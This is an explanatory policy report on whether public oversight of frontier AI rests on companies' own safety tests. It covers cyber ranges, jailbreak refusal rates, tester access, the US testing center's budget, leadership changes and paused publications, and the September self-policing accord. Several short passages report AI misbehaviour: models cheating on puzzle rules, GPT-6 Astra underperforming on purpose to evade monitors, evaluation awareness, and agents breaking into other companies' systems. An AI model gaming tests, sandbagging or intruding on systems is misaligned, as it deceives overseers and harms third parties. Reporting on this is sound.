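# Does public oversight of frontier AI now rest on companies' own safety tests?

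## Who tests frontier AI models, and what a test can show

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes frontier models as a subset of foundation models, which take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can then run many different applications. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier while its performance is no more than a year behind the best, so the set of frontier models changes quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, which the California group gave as examples in March 2025, no longer qualify. In December 2026, frontier models include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

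The companies that develop frontier models do most of the safety testing and hold most of the evidence. When these developers release a model, they usually publish some results in a document called a system card. They usually also have a safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The United States, Britain and the European Union have set up bodies to test or inspect the same models, and a small number of independent organisations also examine them.

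### What the tests measure

Tests of dangerous capabilities measure what a model could do for someone who wanted to cause harm. For hacking, testers often use a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which the model starts with some access and must break further in without human help. In December 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published results from its hardest range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 runs, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. For biological weapons, testers can use expert judgement. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of specialists who received a version of the model that refuses nothing, tried their own scenarios, and scored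 how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

Tests of safeguards measure how hard it is to get forbidden help from a model. They often use jailbreaks, prompts worded to get around the model's refusals. When OpenAI ran its set of hacking-related jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some tests check whether a model misbehaves without being asked to. UK AISI gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic a series of hacking puzzles, each with a hidden string of text to find and rules about how to find it. All five tried to get round the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

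A headline figure normally comes from only one of these kinds of test. UK AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' hacking safeguards switched off, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on, as they are in the public product. The runs show that the models have the ability. A safeguard test is needed to find out whether a criminal with an ordinary subscription could use it, and a conduct test to find out whether the models might use it unasked.

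Finding a danger is also stronger evidence than failing to find one. Brundage and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour evaluators find is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do. UK AISI found in mid-2026 that a model's measured ability changes when testers raise the cap on the computing power it may use. Results also depend on the target. Irregular, a private security-testing company, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. UK AISI saw the same model break into a network whose design had gone through a security review. Both findings can be true because the targets differed, but someone who read only one would get a different picture of the model depending on which one it was.

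A model's behaviour can also spoil a test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, in trials that pushed it to evade the company's monitors, could deliberately underperform without being detected. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, also makes good behaviour in the test a weaker guide to behaviour elsewhere.

Tests can also overstate what a model can do. UK AISI noted in 2026 that its ranges lacked the active defenders and defensive tools of a well-protected real network, so a model that succeeds on them may do worse against such a network. The UK government (2025) described the institute's findings as "controlled tests, not real-world use".

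### Who runs the tests

OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* lists internal tests, outside red-teamers (people the company brings in to attack the model), third-party organisations and the British and American institutes as separate parts of the company's process. Other developers use a similar mix. The testers differ in how much of the work the developer controls.

| Kind of testing | Who chooses the tests | Who pays | Usual access | Who may publish |
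|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal testing by staff | The developer | The developer | Potentially everything, including the model's internals and training data | The developer |
| Internal testing by hired contractors | The developer | The developer | Whatever the task needs | The developer, or the contractor with its permission |
| Third-party assessment | The assessor, within an agreed scope | The developer, donors or others | Mostly questions and answers; sometimes a version without safeguards | The assessor, often after the developer's review |
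| Government evaluation | The public body | Taxpayers | Usually what the developer agrees to give | The public body, within the terms of its agreement and security rules |

In practice, contractors and third parties are harder to distinguish. OpenAI uses the term "third party assessments" for open-ended testing by outside laboratories with their own methods, reviews of OpenAI's methods, and sessions in which experts try the model and fill in a survey. The experts who fill in surveys are closer to contractors than the laboratories are, because they answer OpenAI's questions, while the laboratories choose their own tests. When a developer directs contractors' tests, those tests are a form of internal testing, whatever the developer calls them.

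An assessor that takes no fee still needs the developer's cooperation to see a model before release. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, says that no payment depends on the result, and reports that some decline the money. METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of developers losing control of AI systems, relies mainly on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it makes heavy use of free access to their models.

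The developer's control is easiest to see in the rules on publication. The sample contract terms OpenAI has released require an assessor to submit research for "review and approval in writing" before publishing it, and treat the outputs of an unreleased model as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and accuracy, and METR, Irregular and Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, have all published work after such a review. But under those terms, an assessor who found something alarming in an unreleased model would generally need the company's permission to tell the public.

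The access that outside testers get varies in depth and duration. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths. Black-box access lets testers question the model and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings. White-box access gives a full view and lets testers retrain the model to see what it can be made to do. Outside testers mostly get black-box access, and for days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and UK AISI, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Limited access makes testers more likely to miss a dangerous ability. Embedded assessments, which give evaluators employee-like access to systems, staff and documents, are the deepest arrangement but are still rare.

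Outside testing groups are also small. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes together employed only a few hundred people on frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes third-party assessment as a way to confirm a developer's claims and supplement the developer's expertise, which leaves the developer's own tests as the main evidence.

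Britain founded its institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and gave it its present name in February 2025. The Biden administration announced an American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. It is part of the Commerce Department, has been renamed twice, and is now called CAISSI. At first, both institutes relied on companies to give them access voluntarily. UK AISI reported in February 2024 that it had started pre-deployment tests, meaning tests before a model's public release. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In September 2025 UK AISI still described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations".

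### From a test to a consequence

Public oversight means checks on a company by bodies that answer to the public and can learn the facts, judge them and bring about consequences. Testing the model is only the first of four steps. Someone must then report what the test found, someone must judge whether the result is acceptable, and there must be consequences if it is not.

Heron, an invented model, is a few weeks from release. It breaks into fourteen of twenty simulated company networks without help. The developer's previous model broke into three.

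If the company acts alone, its own team picks the twenty networks and runs the test. The company decides whether the system card gives the figure of fourteen or mentions only "improved" hacking ability. It compares the figure with a threshold in its safety framework, which it wrote and can rewrite, then decides whether to delay Heron, add safeguards or release on schedule. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that Rumman Chowdhury, the head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, has criticised this practice, in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", as a source of biased results.

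A company can control these steps and still report bad news. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the level in the company's framework for a model that can attack well-defended systems without human guidance. In September 2026 it confirmed that Astra had reached that level and released the model with stronger protections. Outsiders also tested Astra, but OpenAI wrote the threshold and judged whether the model had reached it.

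Suppose next that Heron's developer lends the model to a government institute for a week. The institute tests it on its own range and gets an even more worrying score. Both the developer and the institute have now tested Heron, but the developer decided whether the institute would see it, for how long, and with which safeguards removed. The terms of the loan determine whether the institute may publish its results or only share them with the developer and other officials. Those results may well influence the developer. Brundage and colleagues cite British and American pre-deployment tests that found problems which developers then fixed. But the developer still decides whether to release Heron and how to respond to the findings. If the institute objects, the developer can release Heron anyway and decline to lend the next model.

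A legally required outside audit can take more of the process out of the company's hands. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as both checking whether a company's specific claims are true and measuring its systems and practices against a standard, with access to non-public information. Heron's auditor could demand the records behind the figure of fourteen, look for worse runs that the company left out, and order further tests. It would report to a regulator, which would judge the result against a standard that the developer did not write and could impose a fine or hold back the release. The developer would still run most of the tests, and if the law let it pick and pay the auditor, it would also keep some influence over the report. But it would no longer judge the results or decide what happens because of them. A law that required the audit but gave nobody the power to act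 on it would leave that final decision with the developer. Existing laws differ in how many of these steps they cover.

Public oversight of a model depends on internal testing when, at any of the four links, the public can rely only on the developer's own tests or decisions. This can happen in three ways, each with its own remedy.

When no government tests a model, the developer's own test results are the only ones, unless an independent assessor has gained access. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that Meta, Mistral and xAI had been less consistent than OpenAI and Anthropic in working with outside assessors. The researchers knew of no third-party testing of Chinese models before release. Giving public testers more staff and a firmer right of access would close this gap.

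*A test takes place but stays secret.* Officials may learn that Heron is dangerous and may act on it. Legislators, customers and voters have only the system card, and they cannot tell whether the officials' results agree with it. Brundage and colleagues describe public reporting on government assessments as uncommon and limited, with UK AISI sharing the most. More money for testing would not help here, because the officials already have results but have not published them.

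A public body can publish a test result without having the power to act on it. UK AISI is a research organisation inside a government department, with no power of its own to hold back a model. After it published the Zero Energy results, Constantin reports, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that organisations must reassess their resilience. That advice leaves the work to the possible victims of an attack. A published result can still embarrass a developer or prompt a legislature to act, but unless some public body has legal power over the release, the developer decides whether to act on it.

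## The US testing center's budget, leadership and published reports, 2023 to 2026

CAISI, the American government's testing center for AI, has examined frontier models since 2024 but has no legal power over the companies that make them. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards for industry. According to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, no law sets out the center's responsibilities. An administration can therefore rename it, change its priorities or replace its director without asking Congress. The Trump administration has done all three since 2025.

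### Agreements with developers

The center began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up under a 2023 executive order. It formed its first testing partnerships, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Joint tests with UK AISI late that year led to two public reports, one on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and another, dated December 18, 2024, on OpenAI's o1.

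In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. NIST (2025) announced that the center would remain part of the agency and serve as the industry's main contact with the government for testing commercial AI. A few days earlier, at an awards ceremony, Lutnick had described it as a place where someone could check whether a model was safe. "We're not going to regulate it," he added (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

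The center's mission narrowed when its name changed. It was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons. It also gained the duties of comparing American systems with those of adversaries, looking for hidden backdoors in foreign models, and representing American interests against foreign rules that the government considers burdensome. The think tank IFP describes the new mandate as more focused on national security and foreign developments. Most of the evaluations the center has published since then concern Chinese models.

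On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes these agreements as building on earlier partnerships, whose terms had since been renegotiated. A spokesperson told Axios that those partnerships, with OpenAI and Anthropic, were continuing under updated memoranda. The center now had arrangements with five of the main American developers.

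The agreements let the center test models before and after their public release and carry out related research. Developers frequently supply versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* presents the company's agreement partly as joint research on better evaluation methods.

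The agreements are voluntary, so a developer can decline to sign. Transformer points out that neither the companies nor the rest of the government has any legal duty to listen to the center. NIST said the agreements were meant to share information, encourage voluntary improvements to products, and give the government a clear picture of AI capabilities and international competition, but it did not mention informing the public.

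NIST also announced on May 5 that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. The center had by then published only a handful of reports on particular models, so the public could not see most of the results. Transformer reports that later that month the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, the part of its website that described the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

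The center changed its name again in the second half of 2026. NIST still used "CAISI" in an assessment it updated on August 12, but by October 12, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. President Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence", according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 8. The center's formal role changed little. The duties in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* closely follow those that SSTI, a nonprofit that tracks innovation policy, reported in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

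### The budget

Published figures for the center's budget differ because they count different things. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. IFP and Transformer both give about $15 million for the same year because they include a loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects at federal agencies. The fund lent the center $10 million across fiscal 2025 and 2026, so about half counts toward 2026. Another figure, $55 million, also covers NIST's wider AI research and so overstates what the center itself receives.

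The loan covers only those two years. Without a larger appropriation, the center would have about a third less to spend in fiscal 2027 than in 2026. The White House requested $27 million for the center for fiscal 2027, with a base of $11 million and another $16 million for faster tests of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill to authorise $20 million a year, but Congress must still appropriate the money. Five weeks after fiscal 2027 began on October 1, 2026, ABC News still reported the center's allocation as $10 million a year.

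ABC News puts that at about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times the American funding and more than three times as many staff. The funding ratios differ because ABC News starts from a US budget of $10 million and Transformer from $15 million, but both imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million a year. The gap is wider still relative to the size of each government. IFP calculated that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of total public spending that Britain devotes to its institute.

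IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total, so the $10 million appropriation would pay for fewer than 30 people, with nothing left for the computing power that large tests need. IFP estimated that a minimal version of the center would cost $26 million a year, and that one able to do everything in the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 would cost $84 million. IFP was arguing for a bigger budget, so its higher figure is partly a judgement about how much the center should do. But the White House's own request of $27 million was close to IFP's minimum.

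### Three heads in four months

The center had three heads between April and July 2026. The first was Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher. Transformer reports that the White House had him removed after four days, partly because it was hostile to Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. ABC News also reports that the center hired and lost a director within days in April.

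Chris Fall took over the same month and was director when the center announced the May agreements. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he resigned on July 20, and a Commerce official told Axios that his appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST, the center's parent agency, on June 30, also became the center's acting director. The Commerce Department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but on November 8 the post was still open and Raman was running both organizations.

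The center kept testing through these changes. Two people familiar with its work told Transformer in July that its research on frontier models was continuing as before. Transformer described the center's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, naming Paul Christiano, who was the center's head of AI safety and had once led alignment research at OpenAI.

The reports that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models don't show whether American government tests made the models safer. Transformer compared the reports and found that they listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI but none discovered by the American center. The center may still have found problems, because a company can fix a flaw without crediting the tester.

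### The June order to stop publishing

On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had directed the center to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the executive order of June 2. That order gave security agencies and the Treasury a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The center was expected to keep evaluating models and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's story.

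The Journal relied on unnamed sources. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, telling the newspaper that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. The Journal also reported that some officials thought the executive order gave a new group work the center was already doing.

The center continued to publish model assessments and guidance after the reported order. NIST's website lists three assessments and two pieces of guidance released since then, so ABC News's November report that the center "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad.

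| Date | Publication | Whose model |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Evaluations of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, with UK AISI | American |
| September 30, 2025 | Evaluation of several DeepSeek models | Chinese |
| May 1, 2026 | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chinese |
| July 17, 2026 | Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Chinese |
| July 23, 2026 | Preliminary assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with UK AISI | Chinese |
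| After August 14, 2026 | Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Chinese |
| October 2026 | Guidance on incidents, with two security agencies | No particular model |
| November 24, 2026 | Draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps its users | No particular model |

If the order covered Chinese models at all, the pause was short. The center published its assessment of GLM-5.2 less than six weeks after the Journal's report, and it had gone longer than that between reports before. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the system as probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at its release. The center compared its hacking ability with that of Anthropic's February model, Opus 4.6, and found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison. The center had published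 a similar evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May, which put that Chinese model about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

The center had stopped publishing full evaluations of new American models well before officials ordered it to stop in June. The last one on NIST's list is the o1 report of December 2024, about eighteen months before the order, and the center published no evaluation of a new American model after June. It was still testing such models, as its agreements and its count of more than 40 completed evaluations show, but it did not publish the results. The order may have prevented some reports from appearing, though Gizmodo's account does not identify any. Withdrawing the order would not necessarily bring back reports like those of 2024.

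The reports on Chinese models contain some information about American ones. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which the two institutes had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models, tested with their safeguards off, reached an average of 28.5 steps.

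The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that require turning a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a working attack. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target, while the most capable models did so in 20 tasks on average. These figures show roughly how far ahead the leading American systems were. But the written findings do not include each of those systems' scores, or a test of whether the safeguards on their public versions would stop an attacker, so the averages are of little help in deciding whether to rely on a particular American model.

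The guidance contains even less about particular models. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, the federal agency that helps protect critical infrastructure, sets out ten voluntary practices. They are for companies whose AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that break the limits on their task. The practices include monitoring agents, shutting down unwanted activity, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The document does not disclose whether any company has had such an incident.

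In November the center asked for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the help a model gives users beyond what they already know. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) sets a deadline of February 22, 2027 for comments. Such guidance could help other testers produce more comparable results, but it does not replace publishing the results of the government's own tests.

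In October, Scale AI, which builds tests and training data for AI developers, released a chemistry test called DualChem and results for about 30 frontier models. It was the first test from Scale's partnership with the center, which began in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose chemistry as the subject. The test has 600 questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. The best model answered about 67% correctly, and models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. The partnership gave the public some information about American safeguards, but Scale published it rather than the center.

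ABC News dates the first questions from Congress about the halt to August, but Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, had already raised it in a letter dated June 26 (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He asked the administration to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd accepted that the National Security Agency should have a role in testing, but argued that open findings helped other researchers. He particularly credited the center's work on the weaknesses of DeepSeek's models with helping American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. The assessments the center went on to publish were also of Chinese models. In the week before the Journal's report, OpenAI, whose models the center tests, had called for strengthening the center.

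### Reporting to the White House

In October 2026 the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. According to Reuters' summary, they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. A senior Commerce official told The Information that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help run the center. That would be around April, when the White House removed Burns.

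ABC News described a looser arrangement on November 8. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts are compatible, since staff could begin reporting informally before any transfer. But both depend on unnamed officials, and the White House did not answer ABC News' specific questions about the center. It is unclear how far the White House now directs the center's daily work, or whether it can change or hold back findings.

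Critics told ABC News that the arrangement could politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that the center's findings might be altered or muted to suit the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding. The concern about muting is better supported, because Cairncross reportedly helped order the June halt and would now be one of the two people the center's officials report to. Senator Budd's letter also suggests that the White House already had considerable influence over publication, since he addressed it to Cairncross and Kratsios and only sent a copy to Lutnick, whose department contains the center.

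Defenders of the arrangement argue that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the center's leaders closer to decisions on AI. Events earlier in the year partly support the official's point. According to Transformer, the center had only a peripheral role when the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed and then approved GPT-5.6. Fall had reportedly been briefed on the technical capabilities behind the Anthropic decision, and the center appears to have tested the model days before it went offline. But the tests seem to have had little effect on the decision, which presidential aides, cabinet members and business leaders were fighting over.

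If the center's staff worked alongside those aides, their test results might reach decision-makers in time to affect the decision. That would make government testing more useful to officials even if the budget stayed the same. The public would not learn the results through this arrangement, and the same officials would have more control over whether to publish them.

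## The case for relying mainly on companies' own tests

The Trump administration's declared policy is that frontier AI companies should police themselves. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the September accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits. Trump told reporters that day that the executives "understand that they have to self-police", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

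Supporters of relying mainly on companies' own tests argue that a developer knows its models better than anyone else does and can test them during training. They say it also has good reason to test them well, because it will suffer if they cause harm. They also argue that a government approval system would be slower and soon out of date, and that Chinese companies would catch up while American ones waited for permission.

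Some signatories of the accord do not fully accept this argument. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said after the meeting that the way to address AI's risks was "still under discussion", and OpenAI had called in June for a stronger government testing center.

### What developers know

Trump argued from expertise. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he said, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A lot supports his view. Outside testers usually question a nearly finished model for a few days, while the developer's staff have access to its internal workings, its training records and all its earlier versions. The American testing center can afford only a small technical staff.

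Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, accepts that companies need outside checks but wants to build them on the companies' existing safety systems. He proposes independent standards and audits instead of a regulator controlled by the White House.

Developers can also act earlier than outside evaluators. A model can do damage during training, before anyone outside the company has seen it, and only the people watching its training can stop it then. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. An evaluator who first sees a model a week before release would be too late to prevent such an incident during training.

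But outsiders know so little partly because developers decide what to show them. A company that gives testers only a week of questions and answers cannot fairly cite their ignorance as a reason to keep them out. Embedded evaluators could watch a training run as the staff do. The necessary skills also don't have to stay in the private sector. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there are only about five frontier labs and suggests that government assessments could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch.

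Defenders of company testing can reply that access to models is of little use without enough staff to test them. The same analysis considers a proposal for mandatory evaluations by the government's testing center before release, with a deadline after which developers could release the model anyway. It concludes that the requirement would be only as effective as the center's capacity allowed. With its present staff, the center could not keep up with every release, even if it had a right to full access.

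Developers have the rare skills and full model access needed to design tests of, for example, hacking ability, which is a good reason to leave most of the testing with them for now. It is a weaker reason to let them decide what to report and whether a result is acceptable, because reading a result and judging whether the public should bear the risk takes much less skill and access.

### Rules and the pace of change

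Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, told reporters at the same press conference that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative proposals in an earlier report by a House task force on AI. Models change quickly, and a law that listed particular tests could become outdated just as quickly. A developer can add a test in the week it learns of a new danger.

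However, a law can require a company to look for dangerous capabilities, keep records and report serious results without specifying which tests to use. California and New York have passed laws of roughly this kind. The accord similarly names broad areas of risk and sets no technical thresholds, so a new model would not make it obsolete. Johnson also said that consensus had been "elusive", but that is a difficulty with Congress and would remain even if AI stopped improving.

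The reply is that under a broad duty, the enforcer rather than the law has to keep up with the models, because someone must judge whether a company's tests were good enough. This is a real difficulty, but it can be met by hiring people. The speed at which models change is therefore a weak objection to a general duty to test and report, though it is a strong one to writing detailed technical rules into statute.

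### Reputation, customers and courts

Trump said of the AI executives, "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," and added that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). On this view, a developer will test carefully without an official telling it to, because if its model causes harm it loses customers to rivals, pays more for insurance and faces lawsuits.

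A company that expects legal claims has a financial reason to find faults before they cause harm. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over an incident in which its AI hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In its share prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

Customers, though, can punish only the failures they hear about, and the developer often decides what they hear. The victims also may not be customers. For example, a criminal could use a model to break into the computers of a hospital that has never bought anything from the developer. Alex Pascal, the executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that the American people suffer the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. He called for "robust legal liability" and regulation.

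Public opinion puts pressure on AI companies but doesn't necessarily reward the more careful ones. In a September poll described in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. People who distrust all AI companies have no particular reason to choose the one that tests best.

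Lawsuits come after the harm, and a very large disaster could cost more than any company could pay. The law is also unsettled, and Anthropic's prospectus cited uncertainty about which laws apply to harm from chatbots. Supporters of market discipline can answer that uncertainty encourages caution, because a company that cannot estimate its liability may prepare for the worst. They can add that courts work out rules from actual cases, so Congress does not have to predict how the technology will develop.

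In these replies, market discipline depends on public rules. Courts need liability law they can apply, and customers need to know about failures. Anyone who relies on the market to punish bad testing therefore has reason to support clear liability and mandatory incident reports. When Trump gave examples of enforcement, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would catch people who misuse models. Catching those people does little to punish a developer for testing a model badly.

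### Competition with China

In May 2026 Trump cancelled the signing of an early version of the June executive order on AI because he disliked its text. Fortune (2026) reported him as saying that the United States was ahead of China and that he would not put that lead at risk. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the removal of "onerous regulations" among the administration's achievements and aims. On the day of the accord, Trump said that the race with China would have a winner and a loser.

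This argument concerns safety as well as commerce. American law has little power over Chinese developers. If mandatory approval slowed American companies so much that a Chinese company overtook them, American officials could neither test the world's most capable model before its release nor prevent that release.

Whether approval would have that effect depends on how long it took. The June order gives the government at most 30 days to review a model. A 30-day wait would have used up about an eighth of the eight-month lead that the testing center found over DeepSeek V4 Pro in May, and it would use up a larger share of a narrower lead. But the developer can continue its research while a review delays the model's release.

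Opponents of licensing have two better replies, one of which concerns smaller companies. Fortune (2026) reported in August that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework for carrying out the June order. Smaller and open-source developers worried that "government-approved" closed models would become entrenched.

The other objection to mandatory approval concerns the officials who would hold the power. When the administration put export controls on Anthropic's models, it seems to have given little weight to the government's own tests. A licensing law would give the same officials a stronger tool. This objection is more serious than a delay of a few weeks, and it would apply even if China had no AI industry.

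The administration has not consistently followed its own argument. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, notes that the June order is explicitly voluntary but creates review periods and other mechanisms that could "harden into de facto compliance expectations". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) goes further and calls the August framework "voluntary" in name only.

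### Do companies slow down on their own?

Competition can also discourage careful testing. A developer that spends an extra month on tests may lose customers to one that does not, and its caution mostly benefits other people. Pascal blamed "race dynamics" for unsafe decisions. Duball cites a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's executives pressed for faster testing and staff warnings about security went unheeded.

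Defenders of self-policing reply that developers have sometimes held back without being ordered to. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on September 28, the day before the accord. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model".

Anthropic provided a larger example on November 30, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Alignment means getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.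 As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

During the delay, Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, and the pause on releases did not stop it from using new models itself after the 14 days. The measures were Anthropic's own scheduling decisions, so it could change them, and they did not bind its rivals. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

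Even so, a leading developer accepted a commercial cost that no law required, which is evidence that competitive pressure does not always override caution. The decision is less useful for predicting what other companies would do, because Amodei had been the most prominent advocate of slower development among the heads of the major labs, and six weeks is a short time. He also said that no incident had prompted the decision, so it is not an example of a company stopping because its tests found a danger. OpenAI's halted rollout is a closer example, although OpenAI alone decided whether the concerns were serious enough to halt it.

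### The September accord, clause by clause

Trump signed the accord, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is part of SpaceX. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to Zuckerberg. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that he then drafted it, and adds that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

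The text starts from the principle that every company is "responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), and then sets out four layers of controls and audits. The companies agreed on dates for them at a meeting with administration officials on December 3.

| Layer | What each company promised | Dates set in December |
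|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including hacking, biological and chemical threats, and keep models from entering technical systems in unintended ways | Publish a roadmap by December 31, 2026; have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
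| External auditor or evaluator | Have an independent party assess whether the controls work as intended | Hire the auditor by December 31, 2026 |
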